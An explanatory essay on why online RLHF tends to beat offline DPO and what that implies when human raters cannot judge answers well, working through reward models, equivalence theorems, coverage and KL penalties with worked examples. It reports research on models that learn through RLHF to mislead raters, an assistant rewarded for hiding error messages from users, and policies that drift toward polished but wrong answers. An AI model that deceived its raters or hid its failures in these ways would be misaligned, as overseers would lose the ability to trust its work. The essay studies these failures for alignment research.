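# What Explanations of the Online RL Advantage Imply for Training Beyond Rater Competence

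## Online training, offline training and the limits of the rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) then moves the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Since 2023 developers have also been able to use direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs less computation because it trains the language model on the same comparisons without a second model or reinforcement learning. RLHF still usually produces the better model, and researchers disagree about why. The reason affects how much either method can improve models once people cannot reliably judge their answers.

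### From comparisons to scores

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, shows where the comparisons come from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI chose with a screening test. These raters wrote example answers, which OpenAI tuned GPT-3 to imitate, and ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. Each comparison contains the prompt, the answer the rater preferred and the answer the rater rejected, but no grade or reason.

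To get from choices to scores, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a score r, and it makes the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depend on the two scores:

$$P(\text{first answer preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the first and second answers, and only the difference between them matters. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. The rater picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and about 88% of the time when it leads by two. The model therefore allows for inconsistent raters, but not for some kinds of disagreement between raters. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the pooled judgements of people with different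 views can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can fit.

The score r is the number that best accounts for raters' choices. If raters tend to pick the longer of two answers, length raises r, whether or not longer answers are better. The scores therefore measure approval (what raters, or a stand-in for them, reward), which may differ from correctness (what is true or good by a better standard).

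### Two routes to a trained model

Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being trained the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible answer. RLHF has two stages. The developer first fits a reward model, usually another language model modified to output a single number, so that its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. The policy then writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that score well and lowers the probability of those that score badly. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for the second stage, on about 31,000 prompts without human labels.

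A reward model is most accurate on answers like those in its training data, so developers limit how far the policy moves from its starting model. They train the policy to maximize its average score minus a penalty of β times its KL divergence from that model, where β is a number they set. Online training means tuning the policy on answers that it samples as it trains.

DPO has the same goal and uses algebra to skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with a known result: for any set of scores, the policy that best meets the penalized goal multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e to the power r/β, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

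$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where π is the policy, π with the subscript "ref" is the starting model, and c depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores for one prompt, so c cancels. What remains expresses the chance of every human choice in terms of the policy, and the developer adjusts the policy directly until the recorded choices become as likely as possible. Take β as 1, and suppose that the policy has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another. Those changes amount to a prediction that raters will prefer the first answer 80% of the time. If the raters in fact chose the second, training pushes the probabilities back, and it pushes harder the more wrong the prediction was.

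This is offline training, in which the policy learns from a fixed set of labelled answers and writes none of its own. It takes much less computation, since there is only one model to train and no sampling. *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out long research tasks, gives this as its reason for trying DPO. Its training set was about 21,000 preference pairs that a strong language model had scored in advance.

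Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarization and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Most later comparisons have favored online training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that online training did better on all four public datasets they tried, by amounts that varied with the task. Swamy and colleagues list academic, industrial and open-source comparisons that also favor online training. The online advantage is this lead of online over offline training when both start from the same preference data.

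The advantage of online over offline training in RLHF should be surprising. A program that learns a video game by playing gains information from every attempt because the game returns the true score. In RLHF, the score comes from a reward model trained on the same comparisons that DPO uses. Tang and colleagues make this point against assuming that the online advantage seen elsewhere in reinforcement learning carries over. Swamy and colleagues sharpen it with a theorem from information theory, which implies that turning a dataset into a reward model can lose information about what people prefer but cannot add any, and neither can sampling more answers from the policy. They also prove that online and offline training arrive at the same policy under idealized conditions, but their experiments show a clear gap between the two.

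### Two practices that share a name

The word "online" covers two arrangements, which differ in whether people contribute new judgements. In one, the policy samples answers and a fixed reward model scores them, so no new human judgement enters however many answers are sampled. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) classes this as a type of offline reinforcement learning, because all of the reward model's information about preferences comes from old data.

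In the other arrangement, raters judge the new answers. Ouyang and colleagues describe a loop in which the developer collects comparisons on the current best policy, fits a new reward model to them and trains again. In practice, most of their comparisons came from the earlier, imitation-trained models and only some from policies trained with reinforcement learning. The obstacle is the expense of asking people during training, which *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as the reason for using reward models instead.

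The difference shows up when the policy starts producing outputs that were rare in the original comparisons. Suppose it begins to write programs in an ornate style that the reward model scores too highly. With a fixed reward model, nothing corrects the mistake, and the policy's programs become more ornate. Raters who saw some of them could mark them down, and the next reward model would reflect that. An experiment in which online training wins with fresh labels therefore does not resolve the puzzle, because online training had more human judgement to learn from.

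Something similar holds when a program does the scoring, for instance by running submitted code against tests. The tests provide information that was not in any of the comparisons. A verifier, meaning anything that judges an answer, can be a person, a reward model, a program or another language model. Results with one type do not automatically carry over to another.

The terms on-policy and off-policy often appear beside online and offline. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to distinguish training answers written by the current policy from those written by an outside source. In the older reinforcement learning literature, online and offline describe whether the learner continues to interact with the world or works from a fixed dataset. By that standard, sampling against a fixed reward model is on-policy but still offline, which is close to the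 view of Tajwar and colleagues. In writing on language models, "online" usually means only that the policy samples answers as it trains, regardless of who or what scores them.

### How raters fail

So far the raters' judgement has been taken as given. Rater competence is how reliably that judgement tracks whether an answer is in fact good, and it varies with the task. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave ten engineering and computer science students ten minutes per program to decide whether it did what a problem statement asked. The students could write test inputs and run the code, and they earned more for right verdicts. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem and were designed by people without a time limit. The students misjudged 31.3% of the programs that the model wrote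 before any reinforcement learning.

Some mistakes are random. The rater loses concentration, misreads a line or runs out of time, and would have decided differently on another day. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) adds that raters are often paid per item, which encourages them to rush. Random errors waste effort, but they tend to cancel out when many judgments are combined. If each of eleven raters picks the better of two programs 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote picks it about 92% of the time. A reward model that learns from thousands of noisy comparisons benefits from the same averaging.

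Systematic error is a mistake that a verifier makes repeatedly in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that their students typically wrote 2.4 simple tests per program, without complicated inputs such as large integers. A program that works on small inputs but fails on large ones will get past such a rater, and past ten more who test the same way. A reward model trained on their comparisons cannot distinguish this shared error from a correct judgment they share, and more comparisons from similar raters only make it reproduce the error more precisely.

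The students' verdicts show signs of this. Correctness correlated with a student's verdict at 0.49, while the verdicts of two students correlated with each other at 0.63. If correctness were all that connected two students' verdicts, the correlation between them would be about 0.24, the square of 0.49, so the students must also have been responding alike to something else. That was probably whether the program passed easy tests, because passing the two simplest tests for a problem correlated with the verdicts at 0.59, more than correctness did. The sample was only ten students and one benchmark, so the direction of these figures is more reliable than their size. Raters can agree for reasons other than correctness, so the 72.6% agreement rate among InstructGPT's raters does not by itself show how often they were right.

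Giving raters more time may not solve the problem either. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judging summaries missed more than half of the critical errors even with no time limit.

The remaining failure occurs when the rater cannot see everything the assistant did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a software assistant that installs drivers and can redirect error messages to hide them from the user. If the rater takes the resulting clean log as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding failures. Lang and colleagues assume that the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, applied to what the rater believes happened instead of what did happen. Such a rater can weigh the visible evidence sensibly and still reward the wrong behaviour.

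The ten-minute rater is in the same position if the program also alters a database that the rater's screen does not show. Neither more skill nor more raters with the same screen will help. The line between this problem and systematic error is not sharp, though. Casper and colleagues observe that a person with full information but no time to read it is, in effect, missing that information.

Fresh labels fix only part of this problem. They correct a reward model whose scores have diverged from its raters' judgements, as with the ornate programs. If the raters err in a consistent direction or cannot see the fault, new labels from the same people repeat the error on newer answers.

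### Three explanations and two questions

One explanation for the online advantage is that learning to check answers is easier than learning to produce them. Swamy and colleagues, who favour this explanation, call the difference the generation-verification gap. They argue that the comparisons are enough to train a fairly simple checker, and that reinforcement learning then needs to search only among policies that score well with that checker.

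Another explanation for the online advantage is that reward models generalize better than policies. If so, a reward model would give sensible scores to answers unlike any in the comparisons, while a policy tuned directly on those comparisons would go wrong. Swamy and colleagues think the work of Tajwar and colleagues rests on this assumption. Tajwar and colleagues found online sampling most useful when the starting model seldom gave the best answers.

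The last is coverage, or how well the training answers represent those the policy could come to give. A fixed dataset contains only some of them, and offline tuning can change the policy's behaviour on the others with nothing to check the result. Online sampling brings in the answers the policy currently gives. Tang and colleagues examine a simple form of the idea, that online samples are just more diverse, and Swamy and colleagues discuss a mathematical form that they credit to Song and colleagues.

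More than one of these explanations may be true, but they suggest different things about the ten-minute rater. If online training helps because checking a program is easier than writing one, the benefit should depend on whether the rater's checks catch what is wrong with the program. If it helps because reward models generalize well, a reward model trained on short programs, which the rater can judge, might also score long ones correctly. If coverage is the only reason, a large and varied enough fixed dataset could replace online sampling, and neither would make up for wrong verdicts in the data.

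What happens to training when raters cannot check the answers? And when is a fixed dataset enough for safety, for instance to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests? Offline training on data that people have examined beforehand is cheaper and gives the policy no reward model to exploit, but the policy may later give answers that the dataset does not cover.

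## What theory says about a checker learned from raters

Swamy and colleagues give the most developed argument that checking is easier than producing. They first prove that online RL should have no advantage under ideal conditions, then ask which of those conditions fails when developers train real models. Their answer explains how a reward model could get more out of the same comparisons, whether or not the raters who made them were right.

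### Why both methods should give the same policy

The proof compares two sets of scoring rules: those that an ordinary reward model, which reads a finished answer, could learn, and those derived from policies. A language model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities of an answer's tokens produces a number that can serve as the answer's score, so every policy is also a kind of reward model. The proof's main condition is that the two sets contain the same rules. This condition has some basis in practice, because developers commonly build a reward model by copying the policy and replacing its last layer.

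Suppose that the condition holds and that training always finds the best solution available. Leave out the penalty for moving away from the starting model for now, and put in its place a bonus H for spreading probability over many answers. Offline training looks for the policy whose scores make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. Fitting a reward model means searching the same rules with the same goal, so it finds the same winner. Reinforcement learning then has to turn the winning scores into a policy, and Swamy and colleagues prove that this step is a search for the nearest policy in KL divergence:

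$$\arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + H(\pi) \;=\; \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\Big\|\, \frac{e^{r}}{Z}\right)$$

Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The winning scores are the log-probabilities of some policy, so raising e to those scores gives back that policy, with a distance of zero. Reinforcement learning therefore returns the policy that offline training had already found.

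A second theorem restores the penalty and shows that RLHF and DPO give the same policy under one more assumption, called realizability. This means the language model must be able to represent the policy that, of all possible policies, best fits the raters' choices.

Neither theorem requires a large or varied dataset. When the data are limited, many rules may explain the recorded choices equally well, and the theorems then guarantee only that both methods have the same set of equally good solutions. They do not determine which of those solutions training will reach, and Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on which one each method reaches.

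### What sampling cannot add

The new answers a policy writes during online training add no information about the raters' preferences, even if there are millions of them. This follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem from information theory that makes the online advantage puzzling. When information passes along a chain of steps, no later step can contain more about the origin than an earlier one did. In RLHF the chain runs from the raters' preferences to the recorded comparisons, then to the reward model, then to its scores for new answers. The starting model brings in knowledge from its earlier training, but offline training begins from the same model. Swamy and colleagues add that sampling is not necessary in principle, because a developer with a reward model and unlimited computing power could work backwards from every possible finished answer and calculate the best policy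 directly.

The inequality limits the information in a dataset, but not the effort needed to extract it. Filling in extra squares of a Sudoku makes the puzzle easier to finish, even if the original clues already fixed the solution. Sampled answers might help in the same way. Swamy and colleagues make this comparison, although their experiment gave the idea little support.

If no ten-minute rater ever marked down a program for failing on large integers, sampling more programs will not introduce that distinction. The starting model may have learned it from correct code, and the inequality does not rule out training that draws on that knowledge. But training on comparisons strengthens whatever predicts the raters' choices, and this distinction does not predict them.

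### Why a reward model might need fewer examples

Many problems in computer science have solutions that are easier to check than to find. Swamy and colleagues propose that fine-tuning is similar, in that the rule that scores an answer is often simpler than the policy that best satisfies it.

A policy is complicated because it has to commit to each token before the answer is finished. The right probability for an opening depends on how well the answer is likely to end. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, state what this requires when training includes the usual KL penalty. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each token by e to the power q/β, where q for an unfinished answer is

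$$q = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

and the average runs over all the ways in which the starting model might complete it.

Suppose a model begins half of its programs with one opening and half with another. It goes on to produce a working program 10% of the time after the first opening and 50% of the time after the second. If working programs score 1, failing programs score 0, and β is 0.5, the formula implies that the best policy uses the second opening about 72% of the time. A reward model doesn't have to learn that figure, because it scores finished programs, and a working program scores 1 whichever way it began. The policy's target, by contrast, depends at every token on both what raters want and the starting model's probabilities.

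DPO trains the policy directly, so it has to learn this more complicated object. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge the objection that policies and scores can be converted into each other exactly. They reply that the conversion is computationally easy in only one direction, since taking logarithms turns a policy into scores, but turning scores into a policy requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

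The next step in the argument is weaker because the hypothesis rests on an empirical pattern in deep learning that nobody has yet derived for reward models. Large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network could represent both. Swamy and colleagues list several proposed reasons for this and do not commit to any. Classical learning theory holds that fewer examples are needed to choose among a smaller set of candidate rules, but that cannot explain the online advantage here because the equivalence theorem assumes that reward models and policies offer the same rules.

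If the pattern holds, fitting a reward model produces a fairly simple scoring rule, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is best for that rule. RLHF therefore searches only among policies that are best for some simple rule, while DPO searches among all policies. With a limited number of comparisons, the narrower search should lead to fewer mistakes.

Swamy and colleagues prove a theorem about this constrained search. For any subset R_sim of the reward models, fitting a reward model from R_sim and then running reinforcement learning on it gives the same policy as offline likelihood fitting restricted to policies that are best for some member of R_sim. The theorem holds for any set of comparisons, provided that the language model can represent the best policy for every reward model in R_sim and that reinforcement learning finds that policy exactly. This requirement is weaker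 than matching sets, because the language model doesn't need to represent the best policies for reward models outside R_sim. According to Swamy and colleagues, it is unclear how a developer could impose the restriction on offline training directly, so fitting a reward model first is the practical way to get it.

The theorem does not show that real training ends up in a set of simple rules, or that doing so reduces the number of examples needed. The proof does not depend on simplicity, so R_sim can be any subset, including one that contains only mistaken rules.

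### A simple rule can be wrong

Swamy and colleagues do not consider raters who are systematically mistaken, so applying their theory to such raters is an inference. The theory concerns how easily a reward model can learn a rule from comparisons. "Prefer answers that sound confident" is an easy rule, and a reward model will learn it as readily as a correct rule of similar simplicity. The model may well learn it faster than "prefer answers that are true", which can require knowledge of the subject.

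Wen and colleagues, for example, studied student raters whose verdicts followed easy tests more closely than correctness. If a reward model were trained on such verdicts, "passes easy tests" would predict them better than "is correct". It is probably also the simpler rule, so both the evidence and the bias towards simplicity would favour it.

Suppose a policy is trained on such a rule. Before training, 40% of its answers are correct and plainly written, 10% are correct and polished, 20% are wrong and plain, and 30% are wrong and polished, so half are correct. The raters cannot tell which ones are correct and reward only polish, so a polished answer scores 1 and a plain one scores 0. With β at 0.5, multiplying each answer's starting probability by e to the power r/0.5, where r is its score, and then rescaling gives the best policy. Before rescaling, this multiplies the probability of polished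 answers by about 7.4 and leaves that of plain answers unchanged.

| Kind of answer | Starting policy | Raters reward polish only | Correctness also earns 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 40% | 11% | 20% |
| Correct, polished | 10% | 21% | 36% |
| Wrong, plain | 20% | 6% | 4% |
| Wrong, polished | 30% | 62% | 40% |
| **All polished** | 40% | 83% | 77% |
| **All correct** | 50% | 32% | 56% |

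When raters reward only polish, the share of polished answers rises from 40% to 83% and the share of correct answers falls from 50% to 32%. Accuracy falls because the policy shifts toward the less reliable style. Both before and after training, a quarter of polished answers and two-thirds of plain answers are correct. If polished answers had been more reliable than plain ones, the same mistaken raters would have improved the policy. The harm therefore depends on both the raters' rule and how often the starting model is correct in each style. Comparisons that record only polish can't reveal this harm.

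A stronger penalty slows the decline but cannot reverse it. With β at 1 instead of 0.5, the share of correct answers ends at about 40%. As β shrinks towards zero, the share approaches 25%, because almost every answer is polished.

In the last column, the raters still reward polish, but they also give correct answers an extra reward of 0.5. When they choose between a wrong polished answer and a correct plain one, they pick the wrong one about 62% of the time, yet the share of correct answers still rises to 56%. In this example, the extra reward has to be about 0.38 to keep that share at its starting level, so raters who reward correctness by less than that would still make the policy worse.

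The equivalence theorem applies here because the policy can assign any probabilities to the four kinds of answer. Raters who reward only polish choose a polished answer over a plain one 73% of the time. DPO fits this preference by multiplying the probability of polished answers relative to plain ones by 7.4, the same factor as before. Given exact training and enough comparisons of all four kinds, offline training would also finish with 83% of its answers polished and 32% correct, so dropping the reward model does not protect a developer from mistaken raters.

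Real datasets are smaller, and there the simple-rule hypothesis predicts a difference. Suppose a few thousand comparisons are enough for a reward model to learn the polish rule fully, but DPO learns it only in part and raises the polished share to 60%. Raters would prefer the online policy, which gives them polished answers 23 percentage points more often, but the offline policy would be correct more often, at 42% against 32%. If the policies started with other habits, the online policy could keep its advantage in approval but have none in correctness. Wen and colleagues had already observed approval and correctness diverging with human raters.

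A reward model's preference for simple rules can also help. If the true standard is simple and the raters' mistakes are scattered and irregular, the model will tend to learn the standard and ignore the mistakes. The theory is therefore encouraging about careless raters and discouraging about raters who share a shortcut, but a developer can't use it to determine which kind they have.

### The forecast for long tasks

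Swamy and colleagues predict, but do not test, that the online advantage will grow on problems that need longer planning, such as conversations with many turns, agentic tasks with many steps, and robotics. Their reasoning follows from the formula for q. When an answer is a single token, choosing it and scoring it are equally complicated, because the right probabilities follow directly from the scores. Each further step adds more possible endings for the policy to take into account, while the reward model still scores one finished piece of work. Online training gained almost nothing in their experiment on two-word summaries, which fits this reasoning.

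Checking also tends to get harder as tasks get longer, and raters are most likely to lack the competence to judge a month of research or a program of many thousands of lines. The forecast depends on what raters do in those cases.

Some tasks can be checked easily and reliably however long they take. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written for a proof-checking program. The checking rule is simple and correct, so a larger online advantage would be a real gain.

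Most long tasks have no such check, and raters may fall back on signs of quality: a confident summary, a clean log, a few passing tests. Rules based on these signs stay simple as the work gets longer, while a policy that satisfies them over thousands of steps becomes more complicated. The gap between checking and producing, as the theory measures it, is then at its widest. This implies that the online advantage in approval could be largest where raters have stopped checking the substance, though Swamy and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. A study that measured long tasks by rater approval would find the predicted growth whether raters checked the substance or only the signs of quality. Telling the two cases apart would require a later and better test, such as whether the program still worked after a month of use.

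An expert who carefully checks a long piece of work uses knowledge about every part of it, so a reward model that captured this judgement might have to be nearly as complicated as the policy. The hypothesis would then predict only a small online advantage. A small advantage on long tasks could therefore reflect careful raters rather than failed online training, and a large one does not prove that the raters were competent.

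The forecast also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned rule, which becomes harder over thousands of steps. If training stops well short of that policy, the advantage could shrink on long tasks for reasons unrelated to checking. Poor optimization would also limit the damage from a mistaken rule, since a policy that only partly satisfies the rule has moved less towards polish.

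### When the reward model is the weaker one

The simple-rule hypothesis assumes that a reward model can represent the raters' standard. Shi and colleagues drop this assumption and find that either RLHF or DPO can then do better. They judge a policy by the penalized objective that both methods share, with r*, the score that the raters' choices follow, as the reward. They call a set of models misspecified when it does not contain its target, which is r* for reward models and the best policy under r* for policies. Their main analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and exact training, so any difference between the methods comes from what the models can represent. If neither set is misspecified, RLHF and DPO do equally well, as in the equivalence theorems.

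If only the policies are misspecified, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and in some settings strictly better. RLHF learns r* exactly and then finds the best policy available to it. DPO finds the policy that best reproduces the raters' choices, which may be a different one. In the polish example with the raters who also give correctness 0.5, suppose the policy can change only how often it writes in the polished style. RLHF then raises the polished share to about 76.5%, while DPO stops at about 75.7%. The gap is tiny here, and the proof shows only that a gap exists in some setting, not how large it usually is.

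Shi and colleagues also prove that an online version of DPO cannot always close this gap. It uses raters' true preferences on newly sampled answers, which a fixed reward model would not supply, but these do not make up for a policy too limited to represent the target.

If only the reward models are misspecified, DPO does at least as well as RLHF and sometimes better. In an example with the same raters and a policy that can change freely, the reward model can detect polish but not correctness. When raters compare a polished answer with a plain one drawn from the starting policy, they choose the polished one about 68% of the time. The best-fitting reward model of this kind gives polish a score of 0.77. Reinforcement learning on that score leaves 35% of answers correct, while DPO, which uses no reward model, reaches 56%. The comparisons contained some information about correctness that the reward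 model lost, as the data processing inequality permits.

Shi and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in the original DPO paper, where DPO beat reinforcement learning in one comparison. Rafailov and colleagues built the reward model for that comparison from GPT-2 Large, a fairly small language model, and trained it for only three passes over the data.

When both sets are misspecified but offer the same scoring rules, RLHF and offline DPO tie again, and online DPO can beat both in some settings. Online DPO uses fresh labels, so this result does not explain an online advantage that appears with a fixed reward model. When the sets differ, either method can win. Shi and colleagues reduce all of these cases to one comparison. RLHF gives the best policy for its reward model, and DPO gives the best policy for the scores implicit in its own probabilities, so the method whose scores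 are closer to r* wins.

RLHF regains an advantage when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the answer has two tokens, each described by d features, and only k of the first token's features affect the raters' choices. With n comparisons, a reward model's error shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, while DPO's error cannot shrink faster than d / n. This is because q, the policy's target, mixes r* with the starting model, so a score that depends on few features turns into a policy that depends on all of them. If d is 1,000 and k is 50, then k log d is about 345, roughly a third of d. Here k is 5% of d, which is within the 4.2% to 7.5% range that Shi and colleagues cite from an experiment on a fine-tuned reward model.

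This proven case supports the idea that simple rules need fewer examples, but the support is narrow. The theorem does not extend to answers of three or more tokens. The fast rate holds for a method that caps the number of features the reward model may use, and finding the best such set is impractical when d is large. Shi and colleagues also analyze a practical substitute, but its guaranteed error shrinks only with the square root of k log d / n. Their lower limit on DPO's error holds once n is at least about d², and with that many comparisons the practical guarantee is weaker than d / n. The proof therefore shows an advantage over DPO only for the impractical method.

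Shi and colleagues' experiments are also small. They used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and treated an existing harmlessness reward model as the true standard. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by freezing everything except its last block of layers and its output layer. RLHF did better when the policy was weakened, and DPO did better when the reward model was. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, learning a reward model did better than DPO as comparisons became scarcer. Each result comes from three runs, and Shi and colleagues list model size as a limitation.

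In this analysis, r* is whatever the raters' choices follow, which need not be correctness. If raters reward only polish, then r* is polish, and a reward model that learns polish perfectly is not misspecified. The analysis still matters for rater competence because it shows one way that training can lose raters' judgments about correctness. A small reward model may learn the surface part of what competent raters reward and miss the rest. OpenAI's InstructGPT paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, which Shi and colleagues cite as an example of this difference in capacity. However, Swamy and colleagues found that much smaller reward models worked just as well for summarizing forum posts, where the raters' standard may be simple. A larger reward model helps when raters know more than a smaller one can represent, but if they judge by polish, it will only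 learn to reward polish more accurately.

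## What theory says a fixed dataset has to cover

The equivalence theorems describe how RLHF and DPO treat answers that raters compared. A policy can also give answers that no rater compared, and *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) traces the online advantage to these. According to the paper, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty limits the probability of such answers, but DPO's training objective does not.

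### An answer missing from the data

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt with A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10%. The dataset compares only A with B, and raters choose A in ten comparisons out of eleven. With β at 1, DPO fits these choices exactly if training makes A ten times as likely as B. Many policies do that, including these two:

| | Starting model | C-heavy policy | A-heavy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
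| A | 45% | 50% | 82% |
| B | 45% | 5% | 8.2% |
| C | 10% | 45% | 9.8% |
| Predicted chance that raters choose A over B | 50% | 91% | 91% |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

DPO's loss depends only on how the ratio of A to B has changed. C does not enter the calculation, so the two policies have the same loss. The KL divergence does include C. For the C-heavy policy it is

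$$0.50\ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.45} + 0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.45} + 0.45\ln\tfrac{0.45}{0.10} \approx 0.05 - 0.11 + 0.68 = 0.62$$

and the largest term comes from C. Online training would subtract 0.62 from the C-heavy policy's average score and only 0.35 from the A-heavy policy's. DPO's formula also contains β, but there it only scales the predictions about compared answers. The KL divergence is an average over the answers that the policy currently gives, so estimating it takes samples from the policy, and offline training never draws any.

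C could be an unsafe answer that nobody foresaw, such as working instructions for something dangerous. The C-heavy policy would then give that answer 4.5 times as often as the starting model did, and DPO's loss would not reflect the increase.

The two policies have equal loss, but training is not equally likely to produce them. If the model stored a separate adjustable number for each answer, ordinary gradient descent would raise A's and lower B's by the same amount, and C would end at about 6%. In a neural network the answers share parameters, so lowering B's probability can raise or lower C's. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed in experiments that DPO can lower the probability of preferred and rejected answers together and shift probability towards answers outside the data. A model trained on a safety dataset could therefore give fewer of the refusals that raters preferred.

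Real datasets make matters worse because they usually record only one or a few judgements on each pair. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) considers a dataset in which every answer appears in just one comparison and a model that can set each answer's probability independently. DPO's loss then keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero, and the preferred answer only has to keep some probability above zero. A policy that gave C 99% of the time, A 1% and B almost never would fit such data almost perfectly. With a larger β, the rejected answer's probability falls more slowly but still approaches zero.

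The KL penalty is also limited because it measures distance from the starting model, not safety. Of all the policies that make A ten times as likely as B, the one with the lowest KL divergence gives C about 14% of the time, more than the starting model did. Online training also needs a score for C, and the reward model's score is a guess. With β at 1, the penalized objective is higher for the A-heavy policy than for the C-heavy one unless the guessed score for C is more than about 0.56 points above the score for A.

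### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues measure coverage by how much more often a policy gives an answer than the source of the training answers did. In their theorems that source is the starting model. Global coverage requires one limit that holds for every possible policy π, every prompt x and every answer y:

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

Local coverage requires the same inequality, with its own limit C_ε, only for policies whose KL divergence from the starting model is at most ε. Smaller values are better for both limits.

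To show that DPO needs global coverage, Song and colleagues use a case with three answers in which the starting model never gives the third. They assume, in DPO's favor, that the scores implied by its policy are almost exactly right for the two answers in the data. If both scores are too low by 0.01 and β is 1, the probabilities of those two answers add up to about 99%, and the remaining 1% has to go to the third. The starting model gave that answer no probability, so the KL divergence is infinite. The error of 0.01 on the covered answers therefore lowers the policy's value under the penalized objective to minus infinity.

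In practice a language model gives almost any string some probability, so the loss would be large but finite. Global coverage then technically holds, but the limit on how far a policy's probabilities can exceed the starting model's is too large to be useful. If the starting model writes a particular 100-token answer with a probability of one half at each token, a policy that always wrote that answer would give it about 10³⁰ times the probability that the starting model does.

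Global coverage is also sufficient for DPO. The shortfall from the best policy depends on errors in the learned scores, averaged over answers from the best policy and the trained policy, but training controls those errors only on answers from the starting model. The average error can be larger on the first set of answers by a factor of up to the coverage limit, C_glo, so the shortfall is at most about C_glo times the square root of the average squared error on the starting model's answers.

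For RLHF the same argument works with C_ε in place of C_glo, because the trained policy must stay close to the starting model. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R′ and R′, moving away from the starting model can raise the average score by at most 2R′. The starting model has no KL penalty, so the best policy's penalty cannot exceed this gain, and its KL divergence from the starting model is at most 2R′/β.

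This step depends on a bounded reward model. Song and colleagues concede that RLHF fails on the same three answers if scores are unbounded. They defend the assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards, while nothing comparable limits the scores implied by a DPO policy. The difference between the methods therefore comes partly from sampling and partly from the cap on scores.

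Their hybrid algorithm, HyPO, tests whether the penalty alone accounts for the difference. It runs DPO on the fixed comparisons and also samples answers from the current policy, only to estimate and penalize the KL divergence. It uses no labels for the samples and no reward model. On forum post summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate as judged by GPT-4 from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. HyPO still did worse than PPO, and Song and colleagues suggest that learned reward functions may generalize better than their theory allows for. Experiments by Tang and colleagues are also evidence against coverage being the full explanation.

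### How much a KL limit rules out

A rare answer can become much more common even when the KL divergence from the starting model is small. Suppose the starting model gives a dangerous answer once in a million times and the trained policy gives it once in a hundred, while the other answers keep their relative proportions. The dangerous answer is now 10,000 times more likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08, less than a quarter of the A-heavy policy's. Song and colleagues note that the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with the KL divergence, which is why they have to assume that C_ε is reasonably small.

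*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which this weakness makes the trained policy worse than the untrained model. A safe, mediocre answer has a true score of 0.5 and makes up half of the starting model's output. Two rare answers make up 0.5% each, one excellent with a score of 1 and one terrible with a score of 0. All other answers score 0. Neither rare answer appears in the comparison data, so the reward model may swap their scores. If it does, and the KL penalty weight β is 0.1, exact RLHF and DPO both arrive at a policy that gives the terrible answer about 60% of the time. The policy's true average score is about 0.20, against 0.255 for the untrained model.

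Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one that also contains the chi-squared divergence, which grows much faster when a rare answer becomes common. In the same case, with the same β, the terrible answer gets only about 3% probability. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO and still trains offline. It works by pessimism, which means scoring an answer low when the data contain little information about it.

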